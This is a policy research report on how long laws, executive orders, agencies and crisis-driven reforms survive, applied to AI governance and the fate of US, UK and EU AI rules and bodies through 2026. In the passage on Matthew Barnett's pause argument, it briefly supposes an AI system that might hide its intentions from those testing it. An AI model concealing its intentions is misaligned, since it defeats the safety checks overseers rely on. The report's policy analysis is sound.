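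Continued attention also makes a repeal less likely to last, because it keeps the repeal's opponents trying to reverse it. A clear example is the "Mexico City" policy, which bars American foreign aid from going to foreign organisations that provide abortions. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, follow it from one president to the next. Ronald Reagan introduced it, Bill Clinton reversed it, George W. Bush restored it, Barack Obama reversed it again, Donald Trump expanded it and Joe Biden eliminated it.

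A rule that alternates like this is in force about half the time, however long the wait until the critical period. In the earlier example, the rules needed a 60% chance of being in force to be worth a permanent capability gain, or a 30% chance if half of the gain did not last, so an alternating rule falls between the two thresholds. After ten years, it would also be more likely to be in force than a rule with a four-year half-life that nobody ever restores, which has an 18% chance.

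A rule is repeatedly repealed and restored only if both sides are strong enough to win from time to time, which is doubtful for AI. According to the formal model in *Persistent unilateral action*, whether a president's action lasts depends on the power of the interest groups around it. Weak groups may need a sympathetic president to act alone and start a feedback loop that gradually softens the opposition. AI companies are among the richest businesses in the world, while the people who would benefit from safety rules are spread across the whole population. An order on AI might therefore last longer if it created a group with a stake in keeping it, such as firms paid to audit models.

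In a veto referendum, citizens petition for a public vote on whether to keep or repeal a law their state legislature has passed. Ballotpedia's *List of veto referendums* counts 530 of them in 23 states between 1906 and 2024. Voters repealed 344 of the laws, or 64.9%. This suggests that a law's chances are poor once its opponents have the energy and means to force a vote, but it does not show how long a typical law survives, because opponents petition only against laws they think they can beat.

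This does not prove that attention causes repeal, because controversial subjects attract both news coverage and repeal campaigns. But if attention does shorten the lives of laws, campaigners have a problem, since the publicity they need for their next law also keeps the last one in dispute.

### Executive orders

People usually think of executive orders, a president's written instructions to federal agencies, as the most fragile kind of rule, because a successor can cancel them with a signature. Few researchers have tested this. In a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, the political scientist Sharece Thrower mentions a recent book that cites her 2017 article, *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, as one of the only studies of how long orders last. In the article, she asked which political conditions lead presidents to revoke their predecessors' orders. Among other things,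 she expected revocations to follow a change of party in the presidency, and orders to be more vulnerable if a president had signed them while his own party controlled Congress, since he hadn't had to compromise.

Lowande and Poznansky extended her data to cover orders from 1937 to 2021, about 75% of which had never been revoked. *Between Two Fires*, which covers 1949 to 2013, reports that presidents later altered 50% of all orders, revoking 31%, amending 21% and superseding 9%. These figures overlap because an order can be altered in more than one way. Amendments were usually modest, and fewer than 1% of them essentially rewrote the order.

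Both sets of figures imply that orders last a long time. If presidents issued orders at an even pace, the risk of revocation never changed, and 31% of the orders from 1949 to 2013 had been revoked by the end of the period, the half-life would be roughly 55 years. The same calculation for 1937 to 2021 gives about 95 years. These estimates are crude, because presidents issued orders unevenly and revocations come in bursts, but both are far longer than a four-year presidential term, even though a new president can revoke an order on the first day.

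The average is misleading, though, because it includes hundreds of orders that no president had any reason to oppose. New presidents revoke or amend only a small number of their predecessors' orders. In his first year George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders and amended another eight. Obama revoked nine of Bush's and amended four, and Trump in 2017 revoked eleven of Obama's and amended two. Clinton, Bush and Obama had each signed well over 200 orders, so the great majority survived the change of party. An AI order that the other party has campaigned against is in the small group that new presidents target, and a half-life of one presidential term may be about right for that group. Both datasets also end before January 2025, when Trump revoked the Biden AI order along with many others.

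Political circumstances make some difference. According to *Between Two Fires*, presidents are less likely to alter orders when they face a hostile or united Congress, or when the public disapproves of them. These restraints are strongest when a president wants to revoke an order or to change one that is far from his own views, and each restraint matters more when the other is weak. A popular president whose party controls a divided Congress therefore faces the least restraint.

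Whether an order is revoked also depends on what it does. Lowande and Poznansky distinguish a policy from its outcomes. Some orders give away, move or set aside government property or staff, and a successor who cancels such an order can't easily undo its effects. Biden paused construction of Trump's wall on the Mexican border, but the miles already built are still there. A president can't make declassified documents secret again either. Orders of this kind were about 9 percentage points less likely to be revoked, and a change of party in the White House led mainly to revocations of orders whose effects depend on continued enforcement.

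Most of what people call AI governance depends on continued enforcement. A duty to report test results has no effect after its repeal, while an order that leases federal land for data centres leaves buildings and power lines behind. Government's own actions on AI may therefore show the asymmetry between governance and capability that the ratchet argument describes. Anyone drafting a safety order could respond by relying more on measures whose effects outlast it, such as publishing safety test results instead of only collecting them. Lowande and Poznansky note that this approach is limited because many policies do not involve government assets, and presidents often need Congress to supply such assets.

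Their own examples give some reason for caution about how long any order will last. They write that Clinton's work on environmental justice outlasted two presidents who publicly opposed it, and that the order behind it was still in effect. In January 2025, a year after their paper appeared, Trump revoked the order in a single day. It had lasted three decades, including twelve years under the two presidents who opposed the work.

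### Programmes, statutes and agencies

Statutes ought to last longer than orders because repeal requires a new majority in Congress and usually the president's signature. Research on statutes focuses more on what makes them vulnerable than on a single survival rate. As Lowande and Poznansky describe this literature, Maltzman and Shipan studied how the politics at the time of a law's enactment and afterwards affect its survival. They argued that complex laws are more likely to change because their uncertain effects give later legislators reasons to revise them, and that divisive laws are more likely to change because a future majority is more likely to want to reopen them. Berry, Burden and Howell applied the same kind of analysis to federal programmes, whose survival also depends on how the parties fare after enactment.

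A comprehensive AI law would probably be complex and divisive, unlike a short law with support from both parties, such as one that protects whistleblowers at AI companies. The research therefore gives some reason to prefer several narrow laws to one big one, although Freitas-Groff doubts that complex wording or cross-party support would make much difference to the effect he measures. He and Maltzman and Shipan disagree partly because they measure different things. Maltzman and Shipan measure whether legislators change a law, while Freitas-Groff measures whether a policy is in place, even in amended form, because it passed.

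Freitas-Groff also looked at laws in Congress, state legislation and referendums in other countries. The samples of congressional laws and foreign referendums are much smaller than his main one and end earlier, but the pattern is similar. One difference is that proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and taxes behaved similarly. Writing as zdgroff (2023), he explains that policies seem to persist less when legislators can make them stronger or weaker. By that reasoning, winning a negotiable rule, such as the size of a fine or the number of models that need testing, may mostly mean getting a strong version instead of the weak one that would have come later. A yes-or-no rule, such as whether a testing body exists, is more like the referendums.

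Estimates of how long agencies last depend heavily on which agencies are counted. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported in 1976 that, of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923, 148 (85%) still existed in 1973. His count left out every agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973, and many of the agencies on his list had already survived their risky early years. In 2002, David Lewis found that 62% of agencies founded since 1946 no longer existed by 1997. He also argued that changes in political control are a major cause of closures.

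The Lewis figure is more relevant to AI because every AI agency is new. Adding AI to the duties of a long-established body might be safer than creating a new institute with AI in its name, provided that the older body keeps doing the work. Its age protects it as an agency, but it may still quietly drop that duty.

The survival rates in the table cover different lengths of time and different starting groups, so they can't be used to rank the instruments from strongest to weakest.

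| Group | Period | Share that survived | Missing from the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State policies that narrowly passed a referendum | Since 1900 | Just under 80% in force after 100 years | Policies that won or lost by a wide margin |
| State policies that narrowly failed one | Since 1900 | Just under 40% in force after 100 years | Policies that won or lost by a wide margin |
| Executive orders | 1937–2021 | About 75% never revoked | Orders that presidents amended but kept |
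| Executive orders | 1949–2013 | 69% not revoked, 50% not altered at all | Mass revocations since 2013 |
| State laws that faced a veto referendum | 1906–2024 | 35% | Laws that nobody challenged |
| Federal organisations that existed in 1923 | To 1973 | 85% | Agencies that came and went in between |
| Federal agencies founded since 1946 | To 1997 | 38% | Agencies founded before 1946 |

The spread from 35% to 85% depends more on which policies researchers chose to study than on the type of rule. Policies that nobody is attacking survive more often than those that are new or under attack. Whether an AI rule is a statute or an order probably matters less than whether it is new or under attack, although a statute has the advantage that opponents must assemble a majority to repeal it.

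### What the survival rates leave out

All of these studies measure whether a rule or agency still exists. That can make governance look sturdier than it is, because opponents can also erode a rule that stays in force. The Lewis data, for example, would count an agency that lost half its inspectors as surviving. Lowande and Poznansky cite research showing that political fights over implementation can steer a law away from its stated purpose without any repeal.

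Counting revocations can also make governance look more fragile than it is. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 executive orders with a single order, which accounted for about 23% of all the revocations in the dataset researchers had been using. The White House called the revoked orders obsolete or inactive, and most had long since served their purpose. Thrower's main results weaken when she leaves out Reagan's order. An order's formal status is therefore a poor guide to its effect, since some orders do nothing while still in force, and revoking them makes no practical difference.

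Close votes are also a special group, because a policy that wins by a wide margin would more often have passed eventually without that win. Freitas-Groff simulated this and found that persistence after 100 years was about 25% lower for proposals with more than 55% support. If most voters want AI safety testing, a law that requires it may last a long time, but campaigners can claim less of the credit, because another government would probably have passed something similar.

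He also has too few cases on any one subject to say whether a particular area, such as pollution regulation, differs from the rest. AI is further from his sample than pollution is, because few of the state policies in it concerned a technology that changed greatly from year to year, and few faced an industry with as much money to spend on reversing them as the AI industry has. Fast change also weakens rules that nobody tries to repeal. For example, a law that covers models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power will miss dangerous models once developers can get the same abilities with less.

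Freitas-Groff notes that a policy's impact can change over time, and that a policy might stop mattering after 50 years even if it is still in place. He suggests that someone who expects transformative AI to upend everything should perhaps base their estimate on when that happens rather than on how long the policy stays in force. A law meant to prevent a catastrophe might also lose its purpose if someone removes the danger in another way.

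## Histories of reforms won in a burst of public attention

Statistics on how long laws last mix laws that passed quietly with laws that passed because much of the public was suddenly frightened or angry. An AI rule won through a burst of public attention resembles the second group, so earlier reforms won that way are a closer comparison than laws in general. Scholars disagree about what effects remain once public attention fades.

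### Three accounts of the aftermath

The economist Anthony Downs called the rise and fall of public interest the issue-attention cycle. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, divided it into five stages:

1. A problem is already serious, and experts may be alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
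3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. They become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about it, and another issue catches their attention.
5. The problem stays in the background, with occasional revivals of interest.

Interest fades in this account, but Downs thought that the institutions and programmes people create while they are alarmed "almost always persist". He gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of the War on Poverty of the 1960s and was still operating when he wrote. But Richard Nixon's administration started dismantling the office in 1973, Congress replaced it in 1975, and its successor closed in 1981. Some of the office's programmes had moved to other departments by then, and one of them, the pre-school programme Head Start, still runs.

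Downs expected the cycle only for problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit powerful groups, and can't hold the public's interest for long. AI benefits powerful groups, but its worst dangers would affect everybody and new models keep making news, so attention to AI may not fade as it does in Downs's cycle.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Anthony Downs's idea on 2,071 changes to American federal bodies between March 1933 and July 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas that peaked in the middle of the period, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, and they concluded that government interest falls from its peak but stays above its old level. The 66% probably overstates the effect, because their "1970s" run to the middle of 1982 and their "1930s" are missing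 more than three years. If their counts are divided by the number of years, welfare bodies changed about twice as often after the 1960s as before, but transport bodies changed less often (1.8 times a year, down from 2.2).

The study found that governments typically replaced a new body with another that dealt with similar problems, rather than leaving it alone or simply abolishing it. In commerce, 76% of the changes in the 1940s were replacements, compared with 38% in the 1930s, when the New Deal was creating new bodies. A replacement keeps a government body working on the subject, but it also lets the government of the day change the body's purpose.

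The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones are more optimistic about what public attention can achieve. In their theory, small groups of officials, specialists and companies make policy on most subjects out of public view. They call a group dominated by a single interest a policy monopoly, and it depends on a favourable public image. According to Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, the American nuclear industry had such a monopoly while people associated reactors with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents got people to associate reactors with danger and environmental damage. Newcomers in Congress and elsewhere then felt entitled to rewrite the rules and create new institutions, which stay in place after the public loses interest.

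Baumgartner and colleagues use crime as their example of a burst. After riots in American cities, Congress passed a large crime bill in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. But the agency that distributed much of the money closed in 1982, so not everything a burst creates lasts. Baumgartner and colleagues note that legislators often weaken a reform even after it reaches the top of the agenda. Attention can also build institutions that promote a technology. The 1954 law that opened nuclear power to private companies gave one agency the job of both encouraging and regulating them, and Congress took 20 years to separate the two roles.

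The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows sharply in a crisis and never shrinks all the way back. In a summary for Econlib, an online economics library, he wrote that governments reversed much of their growth after the two world wars, but some of their new powers stayed in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, dates from the New Deal. Many Americans who had opposed big government in 1930 also came to support it after 15 years of depression and war.

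Higgs calls this a ratchet effect. In a 2011 interview, quoted in the Ron Paul Institute's *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect* (2021), he explained that government shrinks after a crisis, but not to the level it would have reached without the crisis. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he quotes the sociologist William Graham Sumner, who wrote that a social experiment "never can be got out again". This is the opposite of the ratchet argument about AI, because here governance is what nobody can fully undo.

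It is unclear from Higgs's figures how much the crises mattered. American government spending rose from 7.5% of GDP in 1913 to 27% in 1960. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet its government spending rose from 10.4% to 31% over the same years and reached 64.1% in 1996, the highest share among 17 rich countries. Much of the growth would probably have happened without the wars, and Higgs agrees that the crises came on top of a long upward trend.

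Even if Higgs is right that government as a whole keeps growing, a particular law can still disappear. His examples are mostly powers and payments, which officials or voters have reason to defend. Another Econlib article adds the surveillance powers that the American government gained after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials use such powers every day, but they would lose much less if a rule restraining AI companies were repealed. If an AI crisis made the state permanently larger, the growth could easily be in military AI projects or government control of chips, and officials could use either to speed up AI development.

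### Four reforms and what is left of them

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. It never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed it for the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices. His drug bill was in trouble until the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress then passed the bill unanimously, and President John F. Kennedy signed it that October.

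Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days. Since then, it has needed the FDA's approval and has had to prove that the drug is safe and effective. Both requirements are still law more than 60 years later. Congress has since given generic drugs a shorter route to approval, in 1984, and allowed the FDA to accept one large trial with supporting evidence instead of the two it had usually required, in 1997.

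Requiring proof that a drug works would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Kefauver had drafted the reform before the thalidomide scandal, which got it passed. His measures to lower prices, the original purpose of the investigation, were removed before the bill passed.

The Dodd-Frank Act, which President Barack Obama signed in July 2010 after the financial crisis, has fared less well. According to Lavertu (2013), public attention lasted long enough for the law to pass, but the law left many of the specifics to agencies. The financial industry could then fight over each rule separately, with few people watching.

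Congress began repealing parts of the Dodd-Frank Act in December 2014, when it removed most of a section that would have forced banks to move some derivatives trading into separate companies. In 2017 the House of Representatives voted to undo far more, but the Senate never took up the bill. A narrower bill passed in May 2018 with votes from both parties and raised the size at which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve, in its own review, blamed the failure partly on the looser standards that followed the 2018 law. In 2025 the Trump administration halted most of the work of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Dodd-Frank had created, and Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding by almost half.

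The bureau still exists on paper, and derivatives traders must still send standard contracts through clearing houses, which guarantee payment if one side defaults. The Econlib article treats Dodd-Frank as an example of Higgs's ratchet, which is fair in the sense that banks still face more regulation than they did in 2007. The act is also an example of erosion, because the government weakened its protections without repealing it.

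Public attention to nuclear power surged after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission held up new licences for about a year, then required better operator training, changes to control rooms and emergency plans for the area around each plant. The power companies set up their own institute to inspect and grade one another's plants, since another accident anywhere would have hurt them all. The emergency plans and the institute still exist.

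Orders for new reactors in the United States had already collapsed by the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, because building costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than companies had expected. The accident, which many people credit with ending the construction of new reactors, made this decline worse. Public alarm therefore caused only part of the gap between 1978 and 2012, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction.

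The rules have started to loosen, partly because of AI. Congress passed a law in 2024 to speed up licensing, and in May 2025 Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months. Microsoft, which needs electricity for its data centres, has agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner shut in 2019 and plans to reopen.

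The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. The agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, four days before Americans elected Trump for the first time. He announced in June 2017 that the country would leave, but members cannot give notice until three years after the agreement takes effect for them, and leaving takes another year. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, a day after the election that Trump lost. Biden brought the country back on 19 February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second exit took effect a year later.

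The United States has thus belonged to the agreement for about nine of its first ten years, although a president hostile to it was in office for more than half of that decade. The waiting period delayed withdrawal, but membership did little to restrain that president. Each country sets its own target, which nobody can enforce, and federal agencies were repealing climate rules while the United States was still a member. The agreement remained in force, and no other country left when the United States did in 2020.

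The United States may find it harder to rejoin the Paris agreement next time, because in January 2026 Trump also ordered its withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, and only members of the convention can join the agreement.

### What made reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik examines why some praised reforms survive while others quietly fall apart. He covers taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading, welfare and government purchasing. These are reforms of the sort that AI campaigners want. Kelman (2008) points out in *How to sustain reforms* that they were made on behalf of the general public, without strong interest groups behind them and often with strong ones against them. Kelman led the purchasing reforms in the 1990s, so he has an interest in how people judge them.

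Patashnik concludes that lasting reforms break up the old group of policymakers on a subject, create new groups with reasons to defend the change, and often rely partly on market competition to keep it in place. In 1978 Congress deregulated air fares and arranged to close the board that had set them. Airlines then rebuilt their routes and fleets around competition, so restoring the old system would have meant recreating the board and undoing all that investment. In 1986 Congress simplified the tax code by lowering rates and removing special tax breaks, but the committees that grant tax breaks kept that power and soon granted new ones.

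The four reforms above fit this pattern fairly well:

| Reform | Groups with a reason to defend it | Investment by companies that would lose value | Old arrangement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug law, 1962 | Established drug makers, firms that run trials | Large | Sale by default if the FDA stayed silent |
| Dodd-Frank, 2010 | Consumer groups, clearing houses | Moderate | One weak banking regulator, closed in 2011 |
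| Nuclear rules after 1979 | Plant owners who fear a rival's accident | Large | None; Congress had split the old agency in 1974 |
| Paris agreement, 2015 | Clean-energy companies | Small | None |

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each reform turned out, so the fit isn't much of a test. The table is still a useful way to think about an AI rule.

Firms paid to audit AI models would be the most likely defenders of an AI rule, but they would be tiny compared with the AI companies. Recent climate policy also suggests that a law's beneficiaries may fail to protect it. Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022, and most of the new factories went to districts that vote Republican. A Republican Congress still cut short the credits for electric cars, wind and solar power in July 2025, though it largely spared batteries and nuclear power. Three years may not have been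 long enough for the beneficiaries to become powerful.

Defenders may also protect a programme without helping it grow. Patashnik and Zelizer call Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, a tremendous political success, but it didn't lead to the coverage for other groups that some of its sponsors had hoped for. If auditors of AI models became a lobby, they might preserve existing audits but have no interest in stricter rules, especially if those meant fewer models to audit.

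Companies that have spent heavily to comply with a rule have a reason to defend it, provided the spending was specific to that rule. A drug company spends years and a great deal of money on trials, and if the FDA stopped requiring them, newer rivals could enter the market without that expense. Testing an AI model before release is cheap compared with training it, and a company could dissolve its testing team in a week. Requirements for physical things, such as secure data centres, would be harder to unwind, and companies that had already paid for them would have some reason to want competitors to pay too. But business support does not always save a policy, and Trump left the Paris agreement even though ExxonMobil, an unlikely supporter of climate policy, had urged him to stay.

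There has never been an AI regulator, so Congress can't protect a new system by closing an old one. The nearest equivalent is the existing default that a company may release a model unless somebody stops it. The drug law of 1962 replaced a similar default with a rule that no new drug could be sold until the regulator approved it. Under such a rule, the regulator's inaction blocks the product, and opponents need a new law to change that. Reversing the default for advanced AI would be the most durable of the available steps but also the hardest to pass, and even Kefauver might not have passed the drug law without thalidomide.

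How a programme is funded also affects whether it lasts. Stuart Kasdin found that programmes survive better if they run through the tax code or pay benefits that people are legally entitled to, according to an interview he and Patashnik gave to the Niskanen Center, a policy institute. A body that tests AI models could get similar protection by charging fees to the companies it tests, as the FDA has since 1992. Fees would free it from part of the annual budget fight, but Congress has to renew the FDA's fees every five years, and the drug industry negotiates the terms each time. The consumer bureau was funded through the Federal Reserve to keep its money out of reach of hostile legislators, but Congress still cut that funding.

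### Whether a rule or a halt could last too long

All of this assumes that it is good for reforms to last. Some writers worry instead that a bad AI rule or a temporary halt would be nearly impossible to lift.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause in AI development could backfire. One is that governments present a pause as brief but it becomes a permanent ban, or they keep extending it without admitting that it is permanent. Another, nearly the reverse, is that campaigners win a pause too early, people decide it was pointless, and governments refuse to pause later, when it would help.

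Bostrom also offers a way to judge when a delay is too long. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who lose years of life if AI that could cure diseases arrives late. Suppose there is a 20% chance that launching advanced AI now would be catastrophic. If safety research halves the risk every year, the best delay in his basic model is about two and a half years. If research cuts the risk by only 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months, because waiting reduces the risk so little. With a 50% initial risk, the best delay is about four years in the first case and nine in the second. Including future generations would justify much longer delays.

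Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made the fullest case that an AI pause could last in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society will adopt legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He divided past moratoriums into those soon lifted, such as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, and those that became lasting bans, such as the one on nuclear tests above ground. He expects an AI pause to last, for two reasons. First, companies may have to prove that their systems are safe, and nobody knows how to do that for an AI that might hide its intentions. Second, chips and training methods would keep improving during the pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in capability. The longer governments waited, the more frightening that jump would look, which would give them a reason to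 wait longer.

His clearest precedent is Germany, where the government suspended operations at its oldest nuclear plants for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011. None reopened, and the last German reactors closed in April 2023. But Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had weakened it only a few months before Fukushima. The moratorium lasted because it returned the country to a policy that a large movement had spent decades fighting for. A pause in AI would have no comparable law or movement behind it.

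Barnett's other argument against a long halt weakens his estimate of how likely one is. He thinks only a world government, probably with intrusive surveillance, could maintain a halt for more than a few decades, because any country that broke it could become enormously rich and because training gets cheaper every year. If he is right, most halts would fail early. One commenter replied that countries would almost certainly resume AI development rather than live under such a government. Barnett's range could still be right for restrictions that last 10 or 20 years, long enough to do the harm Bostrom describes.

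Other replies question the aim that Barnett attributes to campaigners. David Manheim, who also took part in the debate, argued that research could continue under a moratorium and that governments could allow particular systems once experts judged them safe. He also thought that a means of stopping AI has to exist before anyone needs it, since governments couldn't build one in time. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the goal as buying time and using it, above all to make human researchers much more intelligent through biotechnology. That could easily take decades, so this answer concedes that the halt would have to be long.

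The histories suggest that an AI rule is more likely to be too weak than too permanent. The rules that lasted had defenders who would have lost something from repeal, or opponents without the money to keep fighting, and restrictions on AI companies would start with neither advantage. A complete ban is the main exception, because the companies with the strongest reason to fight it might shrink or close if it lasted long enough.

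Lawmakers who worry that a rule will become permanent usually add a sunset clause, which makes the rule expire on a set date unless they renew it. After the 2001 attacks, Congress attached one to investigators' power to demand business records, setting it to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed the power repeatedly and let it lapse only in March 2020. The expiry date did little to limit this power because agencies wanted to keep it. A sunset clause would be a bigger threat to a safety rule that rich companies wanted to escape, because they would only have to block its renewal, which is much easier than passing a repeal.

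A safer design for AI governance might keep the institution permanent and let its rules change. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, warns that new AI institutions are hard to alter once set up, and that their original design can help or hinder later policy. But she also observes that in a sudden crisis governments often use the bodies and legal texts they already have. An agency with the staff to test models and the authority to tighten or relax its own requirements could correct a bad rule without a new law, though a hostile government could use the same flexibility to make the rules meaningless.

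## The record of AI rules and bodies since 2023

The table covers fourteen of the best-known AI rules, bodies and promises that governments and AI companies have introduced since September 2023. It gives the date of the main change to each one and its status in late November 2026.

| Type | Rule or body | Adopted | Changed | Months between | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Executive Order 14110 | Oct 2023 | Jan 2025 | 15 | Repealed; one part returned in June 2026 as a voluntary scheme |
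| Memorandum | Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | Mar 2024 | Apr 2025 | 12 | Replaced, without notice and opt-out |
| Agency rule | Chip diffusion rule | Jan 2025 | May 2025 | 4 | Repealed before companies had to comply |
| Order | Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | – | – | Kept |
| Body | US AI Safety Institute | Nov 2023 | June 2025 | 19 | Kept, with new tasks and two new names |
| Body | US AI Safety Institute Consortium | Feb 2024 | May 2026 | 28 | Kept, with a new name and wider aims |
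| Body | UK AI Safety Institute | Nov 2023 | Feb 2025 | 15 | Kept, with a new name and narrower aims |
| Statute | EU AI Act, high-risk duties | June 2024 | July 2026 | 25 | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Statute | Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | May 2026 | 24 | Delayed once, then replaced before it applied |
| Statute | Illinois law on AI in employment | Aug 2024 | – | – | Kept |
| Statute | California frontier AI law (SB 53) | Sept 2025 | – | – | Kept |
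| Statute | New York RAISE Act | Dec 2025 | Mar 2026 | 3 | Amended; applies from January 2027 |
| Promise | Anthropic's pledge to pause | Sept 2023 | Feb 2026 | 29 | Dropped |
| Promise | White House accord with six companies | Sept 2026 | – | – | Kept |

### Orders, a memorandum and a chip rule

Executive Order 14110 gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks. Its most forceful part relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, more than anyone was then known to have used, had to tell the government and share their safety test results. The order did not let the government stop a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 directed officials to review agencies'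 actions under the old order and to suspend or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

By the time the executive order was revoked, agencies had completed many of its tasks, and their reports and technical guides stayed in circulation. The revocation mainly ended duties that needed continuing enforcement, such as reporting on safety tests. One could have predicted this from research on earlier executive orders.

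The Biden order had also told the White House budget office to write rules for the government's own use of AI. The budget office issued them as a memorandum in March 2024, and they stayed in force for ten weeks after the order was revoked. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) compares the memorandum with its April 2025 replacement. The 2024 version required agencies to tell people when AI was involved in a decision about them, let them opt out, have a human review the decision and allow an appeal. The replacement kept the appeal and the human oversight but dropped the notice and the opt-out. A person refused a benefit can therefore still appeal, but may never learn that AI was involved and so may not know what to appeal against.

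Agencies also still have to keep inventories of the AI systems they use. That duty dates from December 2020, in Trump's first term, and has remained in force through two changes of president.

The chip diffusion rule lasted the shortest time. The Commerce Department published it in the last week of Biden's term. It sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced AI chips companies could export to most countries. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

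In January 2025 Biden signed an order to lease federal land for AI data centres. Trump revoked it that July in an order that was also meant to speed up data centre construction. He revoked Biden's AI safety order as well, but the government kept only the policy of adding computing power, which is a small piece of evidence for the ratchet argument.

### Three bodies that lost the word "safety"

Two days after Biden signed his order, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards. The institute stayed open after the order was revoked. It was first renamed in June 2025, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

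In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" that officials had imposed "under the guise of national security". The statement kept the institute within NIST and gave it these tasks, among others:

- to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test their models for risks to national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons
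- to assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition
- to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments

The last of these has little to do with safety and could work against it. The first is close to what the institute did before, and FedScoop judged that its main role looked much the same.

The institute's second change of name means less than the first. According to the Commerce Department, Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the order leaves existing regulations, contracts and grants unchanged. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the 2025 description of the institute's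 job, with "AI" changed to "SI". The institute was still working on 24 November 2026, when it asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The institute's position inside the government is less secure than its record suggests. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that its director took the job in April 2026 and resigned three months later, and that the head of the Commerce office above it became acting director. In October, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. That could give the institute more influence over decisions or leave it short of leaders. The same report says a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which suggests the administration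 values the testing but is unhappy with how Commerce runs it.

Congress could make the institute harder to close by writing it into law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) has a subtitle on the institute. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the bill on 26 February 2026 (U.S. Senate, *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools*, 2026). The same four senators had introduced a similar bill in April 2024, but it never passed. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) drafted its own text, which would give Commerce 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. Unless a bill like these becomes law, a Commerce Secretary can close the institute about as easily as an earlier one created it.

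NIST had also gathered companies, universities and other groups into an AI Safety Institute Consortium. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*, NIST announced on 29 May 2026 that it had renamed this the NIST AI Consortium and widened its scope. The consortium now aims to promote American AI as well as measure it, and one of its six groups works on chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or results. Membership grew from about 200 organisations to about 280, but without those records outsiders could not tell whether the consortium was doing anything.

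A Conservative government founded the British AI Safety Institute, also in November 2023, and the Labour government elected in July 2024 kept it. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security and none on bias or free speech. Labour had promised binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government's update on AI in September 2026 listed no such bill.

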